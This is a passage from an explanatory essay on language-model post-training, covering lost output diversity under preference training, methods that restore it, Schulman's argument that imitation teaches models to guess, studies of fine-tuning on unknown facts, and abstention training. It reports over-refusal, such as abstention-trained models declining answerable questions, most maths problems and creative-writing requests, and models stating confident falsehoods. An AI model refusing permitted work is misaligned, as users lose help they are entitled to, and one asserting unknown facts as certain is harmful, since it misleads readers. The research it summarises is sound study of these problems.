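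Models from different companies also give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and described the answers as two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, with a long tail of rarer images and no second cluster. It appeared in 90.2% of the answers that the original researchers shared.

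*Artificial Hivemind* mainly measured how similar answers to the same prompt were, and treated a score of 0.8 out of 1 as a sign of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20–32% of pairs expressing different ideas also score above 0.8, because they answer the same question in the same style. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But no one collected human answers for comparison, and those might also be similar, since people have compared time to a river since antiquity.

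*NoveltyBench* and *Artificial Hivemind* show that finished chat models repeat themselves and one another, which counts against any claim that preference training eliminates such repetition. But neither paper compares models before and after preference training, and part of the sameness could come from pretraining on much the same text.

### Raters who like familiar text

The amplification formula needs some difference in score before it can narrow anything, and human raters may supply one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose that raters prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no better, and they write the reward as

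$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

with a noise term left out here. The second part is higher for text that a pretrained model finds more likely, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the best model gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, the bias raises every probability to a power greater than one, which favours answers that were already common. For example, four equally good poems might have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.05, the power is 3, and after rescaling to sum to 1, the probabilities become 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01.

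*Verbalized Sampling* looked for the bias in 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate correctness and helpfulness separately. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. Answers that had a higher probability under a pretrained model tended to get higher helpfulness ratings, and the estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another.

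These values can't be used directly in the exponent, because the estimate uses the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Taken at face value, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 means that an answer whose average log-probability per token is 0.1 higher gains 0.057 in score. At $\beta = 0.05$, that would roughly triple its probability relative to its rival's. The pairs are also matched only on correctness. Clear writing is often predictable, so some of the apparent preference for familiar text may be a reasonable preference for clarity.

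If raters are biased toward conventional answers, a better reward model does not remove that bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfect estimate of raters' preferences would include this bias, and that collecting more comparisons would not help.

The trained model retains some of the lost variety. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked Tulu-70B after DPO for several continuations with a probability for each, its diversity score was around 30%, compared with 10.8% when they asked for one. Human raters also found the outputs of this method more varied. On a scale from 1 to 4, the variety of jokes rose from 1.83 to 3.01, although asking for a list of five jokes reached 2.93. However, Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for original or unexpected metaphors made the answers less similar on their measures but did not clearly increase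 the number of different ideas. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, a study of book reviews and code, found that changing prompts and sampling was not enough to restore variety.

### Preference pairs that favour rare answers

A developer can also change what the preference data rewards. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss but chooses the preference pairs differently. In its method, DivPO, the model writes many answers to a prompt and a reward model scores them. The chosen answer is the most unusual of those near the top of the score range, and the rejected answer is the most typical of those near the bottom. An answer can count as unusual because the model gives it a low probability, because its words are rare among the other answers, or because another language model judges it the least like the rest.

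When asked to list five keywords for a story, a DivPO model gave answers that were 74.6% more varied than a DPO model's, but its quality score was 6.4% lower. Lanchantin and colleagues then had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write a paragraph-long story from each list, with 16 stories per title. In the table, the percentage after DivPO is the share of the score range that counts as good enough to be chosen.

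| Source of the keywords | Different words in 16 stories | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before further training | 766 | 0.1609 |
| Supervised tuning | 704 | 0.1633 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

The loosest setting produces 30% more different words than DPO, but its quality score is about 7% lower. The size of this drop in quality is uncertain because the same reward model scored the answers for training and measured the final quality. If the reward model favors familiar text, as the raters do, it would give a lower score to an unusual story that readers might like just as much.

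GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards instead. Under the ratio formula, two answers end up equally likely when the one that is rarer under the reference model scores higher by $\beta$ times the log of how many times more likely that model makes the other. Their method, MARA, gives this bonus to every answer that is good enough. At $\beta = 0.05$, a good haiku that is 50 times less likely than a good rhyming poem would get about 0.2 extra points. They report more variety with no loss of quality, in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

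Work on creative writing has taken similar routes. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training data, describes a 2025 method by Chung and colleagues that gives unusual answers more weight in the objective. It also describes Creative Preference Optimization, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. *Creative Priming* (2026) leaves the model that writes the answer unchanged and trains a second model to write a short text for the first model's prompt. Training then reinforces a way of starting the creative process rather than any particular answer.

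### Lost variety or lost mistakes

Defenders of preference training can reply that much of the lost variety was not worth having. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) gives the example of a math problem, for which the ideal model returns only the correct answer. Its main hypothesis is that post-training removes only low-quality information. It also suggests that the longer answers of trained models may combine views that a base model would spread across several answers.

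Removing a bad answer lowers most measures of variety. In the earlier example of three good poems and a bad one, RLHF lowered the entropy from 1.28 to 1.12 nats, although no good poem became less likely.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, count variety only among answers that are good enough. They gave Llama models from different training stages 108 open-ended programming tasks and had them write 32 programs for each. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input, and two programs were different if any of their outputs differed. By this measure, models with preference training were more varied than models with supervised tuning alone, though the difference was not statistically significant for DPO alone. On 100 story prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini judging quality and similarity, the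 preference-trained models wrote stories that were more alike, but they still scored higher on variety when the measure took quality into account.

When Shypula and colleagues considered only valid programs, the preference-trained models produced more repeats. Suppose a supervised model writes 32 programs, of which 10 are valid and 9 of those are different, while a preference-trained model writes 28 valid programs, of which 14 are different. The second model gives a user more to choose from, but half of its valid programs are repeats. The study's main score for programs counts a valid program and an invalid one as different. A model that wrote the same valid program half the time and invalid code the other half would score about 0.5, so the overall gain in program variety is less certain than the increase in repetition among valid programs.

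A test that separates lost variety from lost mistakes has to compare the models within the acceptable answers. If $G$ is the set of acceptable answers to a prompt, pure removal of bad answers means

$$\pi_{\mathrm{pref}}(y\mid x,\, y\in G) = \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x,\, y\in G)$$

and any narrowing beyond that shows up as a more concentrated distribution on the left. Judges would have to decide only whether each answer is acceptable, since asking which is best would bring back their taste for the familiar. The comparison also needs the same number of acceptable answers from each model, because repeats become more common as the number grows.

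Lanchantin and colleagues' results on another task show why the number matters. They asked models 10,000 times for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation, and counted an answer as valid if it followed the required format. They report the different values as a share of valid answers. The last column is that share multiplied by the number of valid answers. Both the share and the last column are averages over names, cities and occupations.

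| Model | Valid answers | Different values, share of valid | Different values, number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before further training | 4,551 | 24.1% | 1,100 |
| DPO on stored answers | 9,925 | 20.4% | 2,000 |
| DPO on the model's fresh answers | 9,999 | 8.5% | 850 |
| DivPO on the model's fresh answers | 9,980 | 54.1% | 5,400 |

DPO on stored answers lowered the share of different values but nearly doubled their number, because almost all its answers were valid. This is consistent with training removing bad answers. DPO on fresh answers produced fewer different values from more than twice as many valid answers, which removing bad answers cannot explain on its own. Every valid answer had the same reward, so the best model under the RLHF objective would have kept the valid answers in their original proportions. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that when a model trains on its own fresh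 answers, its training data becomes less varied as its answers do.

Preference training can therefore give a user more good answers to choose from, mainly when the starting model often fails. But the good answers themselves tend to become more alike, so this is a weaker claim than the single-demonstration problem seems to support. Developers who want more variety among good answers have to reward it or choose preference pairs that favor it, and they can also build it into the demonstrations. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) used instruction tuning to teach models to mark certain passages as creative and write them more as a pretrained model would. Annotators found the resulting stories more creative than those of the ordinary post-trained models in 70.3% of cases, and the stories were no worse in quality.

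## Why imitation can teach a model to guess

A question about where someone was born has one right answer, and a demonstrator who knows it will write it down, even if the model doesn't know it. Instruction tuning still makes that answer more probable, and this may teach the model to name a town whenever someone asks for a birthplace, even when it doesn't know the right one.

### Schulman's argument

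The talk that convinced Goldberg was a lecture by John Schulman at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2023. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman described a pretrained model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a web of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on this graph. The tuning data might include a question about the genre of Star Wars, with the answer "Sci-Fi". The model probably has this fact already, so the pair only teaches it to look the fact up and state it. Another question might be about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo". If the graph does not contain that film, the model has nothing to look up, but training still rewards it for giving the title.

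The title doesn't help the model answer any other question. Goldberg points out that the model may just memorise this one pair, which does little harm or good. But instruction tuning is meant to make the model generalise, and if it generalises from this pair, it learns to produce plausible answers to new questions even when it lacks the information to answer them.

The model could learn to always give an answer, or to answer only when it knows and otherwise say that it doesn't. On questions whose answers the model knows, both rules produce the same text, so those demonstrations don't favour either. Suppose instead that the demonstrator correctly answers a question that the model gets right 40% of the time when it answers. If the model always answers, its loss is 0.92. If it says "I don't know" 99 times out of 100, it gives the right answer with a probability of only 0.004, and its loss is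 5.5. Every fact that the demonstrator knew and the model didn't therefore favours the rule of always answering.

Some demonstrators could write "I don't know", but they would have to do so for the questions the model can't answer, and they usually don't know which those are. Schulman thought that demonstrations could teach a model how to express doubt but not when to express it, and he left that to reinforcement learning.

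### Averaging over what the demonstrator knew

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, list several earlier statements of this conjecture, the oldest of them by Leo Gao in 2021. Gao's version is more general. Let $h$ stand for whatever the demonstrator knows and the model cannot see, and suppose the demonstrator writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $P(y\mid x,h)$. An imitator that sees only $x$ reaches the lowest loss with

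$$\pi(y\mid x) = \sum_h P(h\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,h)$$

The model's distribution over answers is an average over everything the demonstrator might have known, weighted by how likely each possibility is given the prompt. Drawing an answer from this average gives the same results as picking one possibility at random, with those weights, and then writing what a demonstrator who had observed it would write.

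Suppose someone asks where a little-known painter was born, and the model's information narrows the answer to three towns, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The demonstrators always looked such things up and wrote "She was born in" followed by the town. The model that imitates them best names each town with the probability that it is correct, and it never hedges, because they never did. Its answer is right with probability $0.4^2+0.3^2+0.3^2 = 0.34$, so it is wrong 66% of the time. If it always chose the most likely town, it would be wrong 60% of the time.

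The model's probabilities in this example are perfectly calibrated, and the loss is lowest at these values. But a reader sees only one town, stated as fact, with no sign of the other two. After writing a town, the model continues as a demonstrator who knew the town would, perhaps by naming the local school and the river, so one random draw can lead to a paragraph of consistent false detail.

"Probably the first town, but possibly one of two others" would be an accurate answer, but the loss penalizes it when no demonstrator hedges. If the model puts half its probability on hedged answers, its loss on each such question is 0.69 higher than if it never hedged.

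Gao's argument also applies to behaviour other than stating facts. A demonstrator with plenty of common sense seldom needs to ask what a request means, and the model learns to ask just as seldom, although it needs to ask more often. The same problem arises when the demonstrator is more skilled than the model, even without extra information. Someone good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, and a model that is bad at it will copy that too. A developer could in principle fix this by putting everything the demonstrator knows into the prompt, but nobody can list all of it, and the model fills any gaps with guesses without warning.

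### Weaker demonstrators and stronger models

The opposite mismatch can also occur. If a demonstrator writes "I'm not sure" to a question the model could answer correctly 95% of the time, the model learns to withhold correct answers. Schulman made the same point about demonstrations with wrong answers. Gao considered this case less dangerous, though it can make a model look less capable than it is. The same model can have both problems. If chemists wrote its demonstrations about both chemistry and old films, it can be overconfident about chemistry and too hesitant about old films.

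By Schulman's argument, models like Alpaca should learn to follow instructions and also to hallucinate more. Alpaca's developers tuned a smaller model on answers written by a stronger OpenAI model, and those answers draw on facts that the smaller model lacks. Goldberg adds that the smaller model may also copy refusals to questions it could have answered.

Some evidence supports this. *Gradual Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Gudibande and colleagues, which found that supervised tuning mainly teaches a model the style of the data rather than its facts, and that the model can then state falsehoods confidently. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examines smaller "student" models trained to match a larger "teacher". Among factual questions that the students answered correctly before this training but failed afterwards, the most common failure was a confident false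 statement.

Schulman predicted this outcome, but the cause may be different. *Distillation Traps and Guards* attributes it to overconfidence that the teacher picked up during reinforcement learning and passed on to its students, which had once known these answers. Schulman's prediction would apply even to a perfectly calibrated teacher, as long as it knew more than its student.

### Tests on questions the model cannot answer

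Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the step from training examples to new questions. Their hypothesis is that a model deals with tuning examples beyond its knowledge by learning a single "blind guess" for all of them:

$$P_{\mathrm{unf}} = \arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} L\big(P, s_i\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the demonstrated answer or, in reinforcement learning, the reward. The distribution $P$ does not depend on the question. In supervised tuning, the best blind guess is the mix of answers in the unfamiliar examples. If the hypothesis is right, the model should fall back on this mix whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

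Kang and colleagues gave the pretrained Llama 2 7B a few worked examples and used its answers to measure how unfamiliar each question was. They then tuned two copies of the model on multiple-choice exam questions. In the first copy's training data, the correct answer was A, B, C or D equally often. In the second copy's data, the correct answers to the unfamiliar questions, and only those, were split evenly between B and C. Both copies favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second's approached an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was.

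One experiment used three datasets built from TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. A model tuned only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. When "I don't know" replaced the answers to the unfamiliar examples, the tuned model gave that reply more often instead. The third dataset had the same number of "I don't know" replies but assigned them to random examples, and the model's use of the phrase did not vary with how unfamiliar the question was. The demonstrations therefore have to use the phrase where the model lacks the answer, not just include it.

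This is the best evidence for Schulman's account, because it concerns questions the model could not answer, and the tuned models differed only in their training examples. It also narrows his conclusion. The second TriviaQA model learned when to abstain through imitation alone, because Kang and colleagues checked what the pretrained model knew before writing the labels. Human demonstrators don't do this, so the problem lies in how people collect demonstrations rather than in the supervised loss.

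Reinforcement learning does not by itself stop a model from guessing, as another of their experiments shows. Two reward schemes both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, but the first gave −3 for abstaining and the second gave 0. A random choice among four options scores −1.75 on average, which is better than abstaining under the first scheme but worse under the second. The model trained with the first scheme increasingly guessed at unfamiliar questions, while the model trained with the second increasingly abstained. Under the second scheme, answering is better than abstaining only if the answer has more than a 60% chance of being right. The painter's most likely town, at 40%, would score −1 on average, so the model should abstain under the second scheme but name the town under the first.

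Reward models can have the same problem. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct. When these models could not assess an answer, their predictions also followed the unfamiliar examples in their training data. If all of those examples were correct, the reward model tended to rate any answer it could not assess as correct. RLHF with such a reward model could reward the guesses it should discourage.

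These experiments tested only one model, and its answers were a few words or a single letter, short enough to measure the whole distribution of answers. A biography mixes facts the model has learned with facts it has not, and there is no single blind guess for the whole text.

### Whether tuning adds the missing facts

Several readers of Goldberg's essay objected that its argument treats the model's stored knowledge as fixed. One wrote that this might be reasonable if tuning changed only the last few layers, but tuning usually changes all the weights, so the model could add "Solo" to its graph as it would in pretraining. Another noted that training on the pair makes "Solo" more likely the next time someone asks, which is what the developer wants.

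Tuning can add facts, as the readers say, but Gekhman and colleagues found that it does so slowly and makes the model less accurate on facts it already had. They sorted questions about people, places and works by prompting PaLM 2-S, a Google model, with each question 170 times, using varying worked examples. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the correct answer, which was true of 36% of the facts. They then built tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested the tuned models on other questions.

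When training stopped at the point of best performance, after 5 to 10 passes over the data, the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned everything, and the unknown examples had become harmful. A straight line fits the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

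$N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the dataset. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. In that dataset, accuracy did fall from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

The damage was worst when every example was unknown. After 50 passes, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions it had reliably got right before tuning, compared with 98.4% for a model tuned on well-known facts. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that were not in the tuning data. For instance, learning where unfamiliar places are could harm answers about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this wider drop as a sign that the model had learned to give answers that were not based on its knowledge.

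The timing does not fit that reading very well. The early passes already reward the model for answers it has no basis for, as in Schulman's example, yet its recall of facts it already knew declines little. Most of the decline comes later, as the model stores the new facts, so it seems more likely that new facts are displacing old ones.

Li and colleagues show that tuning can change what a model knows even about facts that are not in the tuning data. They tuned Qwen2-7B only on facts that it sometimes got right. After tuning, the correct answer was at least sometimes the model's most likely answer for 3.4% of the 71,855 facts it had never got right. It was never the most likely answer for 9.3% of the 34,426 facts the model had always got right. For LLaMA3-8B the figures were 8.3% and 1.1%. Repeating the test moves some facts between categories by chance, but Li and colleagues retested the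 untuned model and attribute a significant part of the changes to tuning. They suggest that the model works out some of the new answers from related facts. It may also have become better at retrieving facts that it already stored but seldom produced. Either explanation makes it hard to separate Schulman's graph from the function that reads it.

### Forgetting through interference

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 8,000 well-known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, mainly on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model's accuracy on known facts held out of training rose to 93% as it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they left the unknown facts out of training, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

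Self-distillation reduced the fall to about 2 points. After one pass over the known facts, the researchers froze a copy of the model, and for the rest of training they penalised the model for moving away from the copy's predictions. The penalty is a KL divergence, like the one in RLHF. The model still learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% without the penalty. Models with 7 and 8 billion parameters showed much the same pattern.

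The effect was smaller in ordinary instruction tuning. In training on 15,000 Alpaca examples, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with standard tuning and 1.7 points below with self-distillation. But standard tuning had first raised accuracy, so the model finished only 2.6 points below where it started, a difference of about six of the 229 test questions.

Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations for the forgetting. The model may have learned by imitation to always answer, as Schulman's argument suggests, in which case any unknown facts should do similar damage. It may have run out of capacity, in which case the damage should depend on how many facts it has to store. Or the new facts may interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations, in which case the damage should be greatest for similar entities.

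To separate these, they taught the model which country each invented place was in. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions, countries and training were the same, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases. After training on a million new facts, the model's accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the town-like names and by about 4 with the identifiers.

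They also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two parts of a town-like name with parts of an identifier. The table shows the results for 10,000 new facts. The similarity is between the pretrained model's representations of the invented names and those of real cities, before any tuning.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
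| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Town-like, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Town-like, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Town-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference is a main cause. They explain it with a simple model of memory in which each name has a key, the vector that represents it inside the network. One training step on a new place $j$ changes the score of country $y$ for a known place $h$ by

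$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j}-\bar u_j\rangle\;\rho_{jh}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ is the output vector for country $y$, $u_{a_j}$ is the one for the new place's country, and $\bar u_j$ is the average output vector under the model's current predictions. The last factor, $\rho_{jh}$, is the overlap between the two keys. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes the model towards placing Milan in Greece too, because the two keys are alike. The formula has the same form as Ren and Sutherland's, a gradient multiplied by a similarity.

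The disturbance from $M$ new facts grows with $M$ times the average squared overlap. This formula doesn't predict the amount of forgetting. If we use the similarities in the table as the overlaps, a million identifiers would cause about 40 times as much disturbance as 10,000 town-like names, yet they caused less forgetting, about 4 points compared with 10.3. Similarity at the last layer may overstate how much the identifiers share with cities, and Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative.

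Other evidence supports interference, though. During training on town-like names, the internal representations of known places drifted by about 11%, compared with about 5% when the model trained on random identifiers or learned the town-like names with self-distillation. Penalizing changes to the model's weights, rather than to its predictions, barely reduced the forgetting.

### Guessing and forgetting

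These results weaken Schulman's argument less than the comparison of explanations suggests. Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before tuning, so they measure only the loss of known facts. Schulman's claim is about the Han Solo question, where the model never knew the answer. A model could keep every fact it knew and still name a town for the painter. The self-distilled model may well do this, because the frozen copy it stays close to was trained on thousands of answers and no examples of "I don't know".

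The experiment with invented names also doesn't rule out learned guessing. Kaplan and colleagues assume that a cloned habit would apply to all questions alike, but Kang and colleagues' models behaved differently depending on how familiar a question was. A habit learned on town-like names could affect mostly questions about towns, while one learned on random identifiers could affect only questions about identifiers. Given this experiment and the drift measurements, interference is still the better explanation for the forgetting, but it doesn't explain how the model treats a question whose answer it never knew.

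Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a possible link between guessing and forgetting. They invented 3,000 people, giving each a birth year, a death year, a subject of study and a university, and taught a small Qwen model these facts for 2,000 of them. They then tuned the model on questions about half of those 2,000 people and tested it on the other half. When they replaced all the tuning examples of one question type, such as what someone studied, with questions about people the model had not been taught about, its accuracy on that type fell by more than half. Its accuracy also fell on the other question types and on real facts from Wikidata.

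The tuned model paid less attention to the person's name when answering, as one would expect if it had learned to guess blindly. If the name never helps predict the answer, training does not reward using it, and ignoring the name then makes answers worse for people the model has already learned about. When Dang and colleagues penalised changes in the attention layers' outputs, accuracy fell much less on the affected question type and on the Wikidata facts.

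In their main experiments, the model made only three passes over the data, while learning most of the new facts took about 20. Its recall of known facts still got worse, which did not happen in the early passes of Gekhman and colleagues' training. However, the model had learned these known facts recently, so they may have been easier to disturb. The damage was also much milder when the affected question type still included some familiar people, unless unknown people dominated.

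Much of the model's knowledge survived tuning on only unknown people. When Dang and colleagues finished the tuning with a small batch of known people, accuracy on people outside the batch recovered almost to the level of a model tuned only on known people. The same examples helped less when shuffled in with the rest. Accuracy also improved on question types missing from the final batch, so the model can't simply have been relearning the answers.

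The damage spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points on reasoning questions that were worded like the training questions but had a different meaning, and by 6.7 points on those that had the same meaning in different words. This might help explain why Gekhman and colleagues saw harm to unrelated kinds of question, since short factual questions tend to use much the same words.

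A direct test of Schulman's claim about unknown questions would keep the number of "I don't know" examples fixed and vary only whether the model had already learned the facts in the other demonstrations. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this kind in *Stick to What You Know*. Their model declined to answer far less often when the demonstrations included facts it had not already learned.

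## Teaching a model to say it does not know

A demonstration should name the painter's birthplace if the model learned it in pretraining and say "I don't know" if it didn't, but the annotator can't see what the model learned. Labels that are right for one model will be partly wrong for another that learned more or fewer facts, so developers can't share them the way they share other instruction data.

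Goldberg considers teaching a model to decline a whole category of questions, such as questions about people. Annotators could demonstrate this rule because it depends only on the question, but he thinks it is a very weak proxy for declining when the model does not know the answer. For example, the model would refuse to say who wrote *Hamlet* even if it knew, and would still make up the length of an obscure river.

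Kang and colleagues avoided the problem by checking what the pretrained model knew before writing the labels. Most supervised methods for teaching abstention do something similar.

### Testing the model before writing the labels

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), an early version of this approach, had the pretrained model answer every training question once and compared its answers with the correct ones. It then trained the model with the ordinary supervised loss on the correct answers, each followed by a question asking whether the model was sure. The demonstrated reply was "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong.

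The tuned models were tested on three sets of questions that have no true answer, such as those based on a false premise or an invented concept. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned to say when it does not know declined 96% to 98% of them, depending on the set. After ordinary tuning on the same training questions, the model declined 2% to 12%, even though the prompt allowed it to refuse. It had declined 5% to 28% before any tuning, so ordinary tuning made it more likely to answer such questions. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, however, ordinary tuning raised the refusal rate on all three sets.

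A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on these tests. Zhang and colleagues also measured average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 94.4 with R-Tuning and 94.0 with ordinary tuning in subject areas it had trained on. In other subject areas, the scores were 77.3 and 64.1. The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with R-Tuning in those other areas, at 74.6 against 78.1.

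A single answer is a crude test of what a model knows. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, and R-Tuning then trains it to express certainty about its lucky guesses. A variant of the method samples ten answers to each question and labels the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure. This usually gave better results and doesn't require the correct answers to sort the questions, but it would count a model as sure of any mistake it makes consistently.

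R-Tuning still trains the model to state facts it doesn't know, followed by an admission of doubt. A stricter version replaces those facts with "I don't know". *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this version as a baseline, asking the model each question 256 times and changing the label only if every answer was wrong. After tuning on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, the model declined to answer 91.3% of grade-school maths problems and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before tuning.

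It declined too rarely on CRAG questions that ask the model to compare two things, such as which is larger. It declined 5.8% of the time and was wrong 43.7% of the time, slightly more often than the untuned model. So even labels based on 256 attempts did not teach this model a general habit of checking its own knowledge. One possible reason is that the labels describe the model before tuning, and Li and colleagues found that tuning can change what a model can answer.

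### Removing facts the model does not know

A developer can also remove unfamiliar facts from the demonstrations, so that training no longer rewards the model for stating things it doesn't know. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) did this by having the pretrained model write its own demonstrations. In a pilot study, they trained Llama-2 7B to write biographies and measured the share of claims that an automatic checker judged supported. The pretrained model scored 39.1% unaided and 55.4% when it could look facts up. But after training on the biographies written with lookup, the model scored 35.7%, lower than the 37.9% it scored after training on the unaided ones.

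Because this method trains the model on its own answers, it reinforces the false claims in them. Becker and colleagues start from the human answers instead and cut what the model doesn't know. Their method, Recall Rewrite, uses a stronger model to split each human answer into separate claims and write five questions about each factual claim. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The stronger model then rewrites the human answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

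They applied this to 3,468 prompts from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. About 79% of the factual claims in the answers were known to Qwen 3 4B, the main base model. After training, each model wrote biographies of 500 people, and other language models checked the claims against Wikipedia. A hallucination in this study is a claim that Wikipedia does not support, and one biography can contain many.

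| Training | Refusals out of 500 | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised tuning | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME, supervised stage | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Like FLAME, Evidence Rewrite starts from the model's own answers, but it removes claims that Wikipedia does not support. UNIT-cut starts from the human answers and removes claims that the model gives a low probability.

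Recall Rewrite raised the supported share by 20 points, but the model declined to write half the biographies and made about half as many supported claims in total. Unsupported claims fell much further, from about 9,000 to about 2,000, judging by the percentages. In the biographies each model wrote, the average number of supported claims stayed at about ten, while the average number of unsupported claims fell from about 18 to 8. Some of this improvement comes from which people the model wrote about, because almost all the people it declined were ones about whom the ordinarily tuned model had made things up.

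The study's headline score, FActScore, rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but it makes the gain look larger because it counts a refusal as a perfect answer. A model that refused to write about 252 people chosen at random and wrote about the others as before would score about 67. UNIT-cut raised the supported share by nine points with almost no refusals and kept nearly all the supported claims, so removing unfamiliar facts can help even if the model never learns to abstain.

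Recall Rewrite both removes unknown claims and adds refusals. To separate these effects, Becker and colleagues trained three more models on the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They varied only how many of the factual claims in the answers the base model knew.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals out of 500 | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
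|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The same 302 refusals had almost no effect on biographies when half the factual claims in the other demonstrations were unknown to the model. Kang and colleagues' "blind guess" would explain this. When every factual claim in the answers is familiar, refusals are the model's only examples of what to do when it lacks the facts. Adding many answers that state unfamiliar facts gives it more examples of answering anyway.

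The result supports Schulman's claim, but it covers one model and one dataset. The answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the first row and 12.6 in the last. A second test used 500 people, places and things, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The change was more gradual on this test, with 97, 45 and 22 refusals.

The model also learned to refuse when it shouldn't. In one set of questions, half were answerable and half were unanswerable because they contained an invented concept. With Recall Rewrite, the model declined 79% of the unanswerable questions, up from 51% with ordinary tuning. But only 62.6% of its refusals were correct, which means it also declined about 47% of the answerable questions, up from 24%. In an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing, which usually doesn't require factual knowledge.

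### Scoring answers, errors and abstentions

Reinforcement learning avoids the labelling problem because nobody has to say in advance what the model knows. The model answers, a checker compares the answer with the correct one, and a model that lacks the fact will usually get a low score. If the model learns the fact later, its score changes.

The scores still have to make abstention worthwhile. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected score is

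$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

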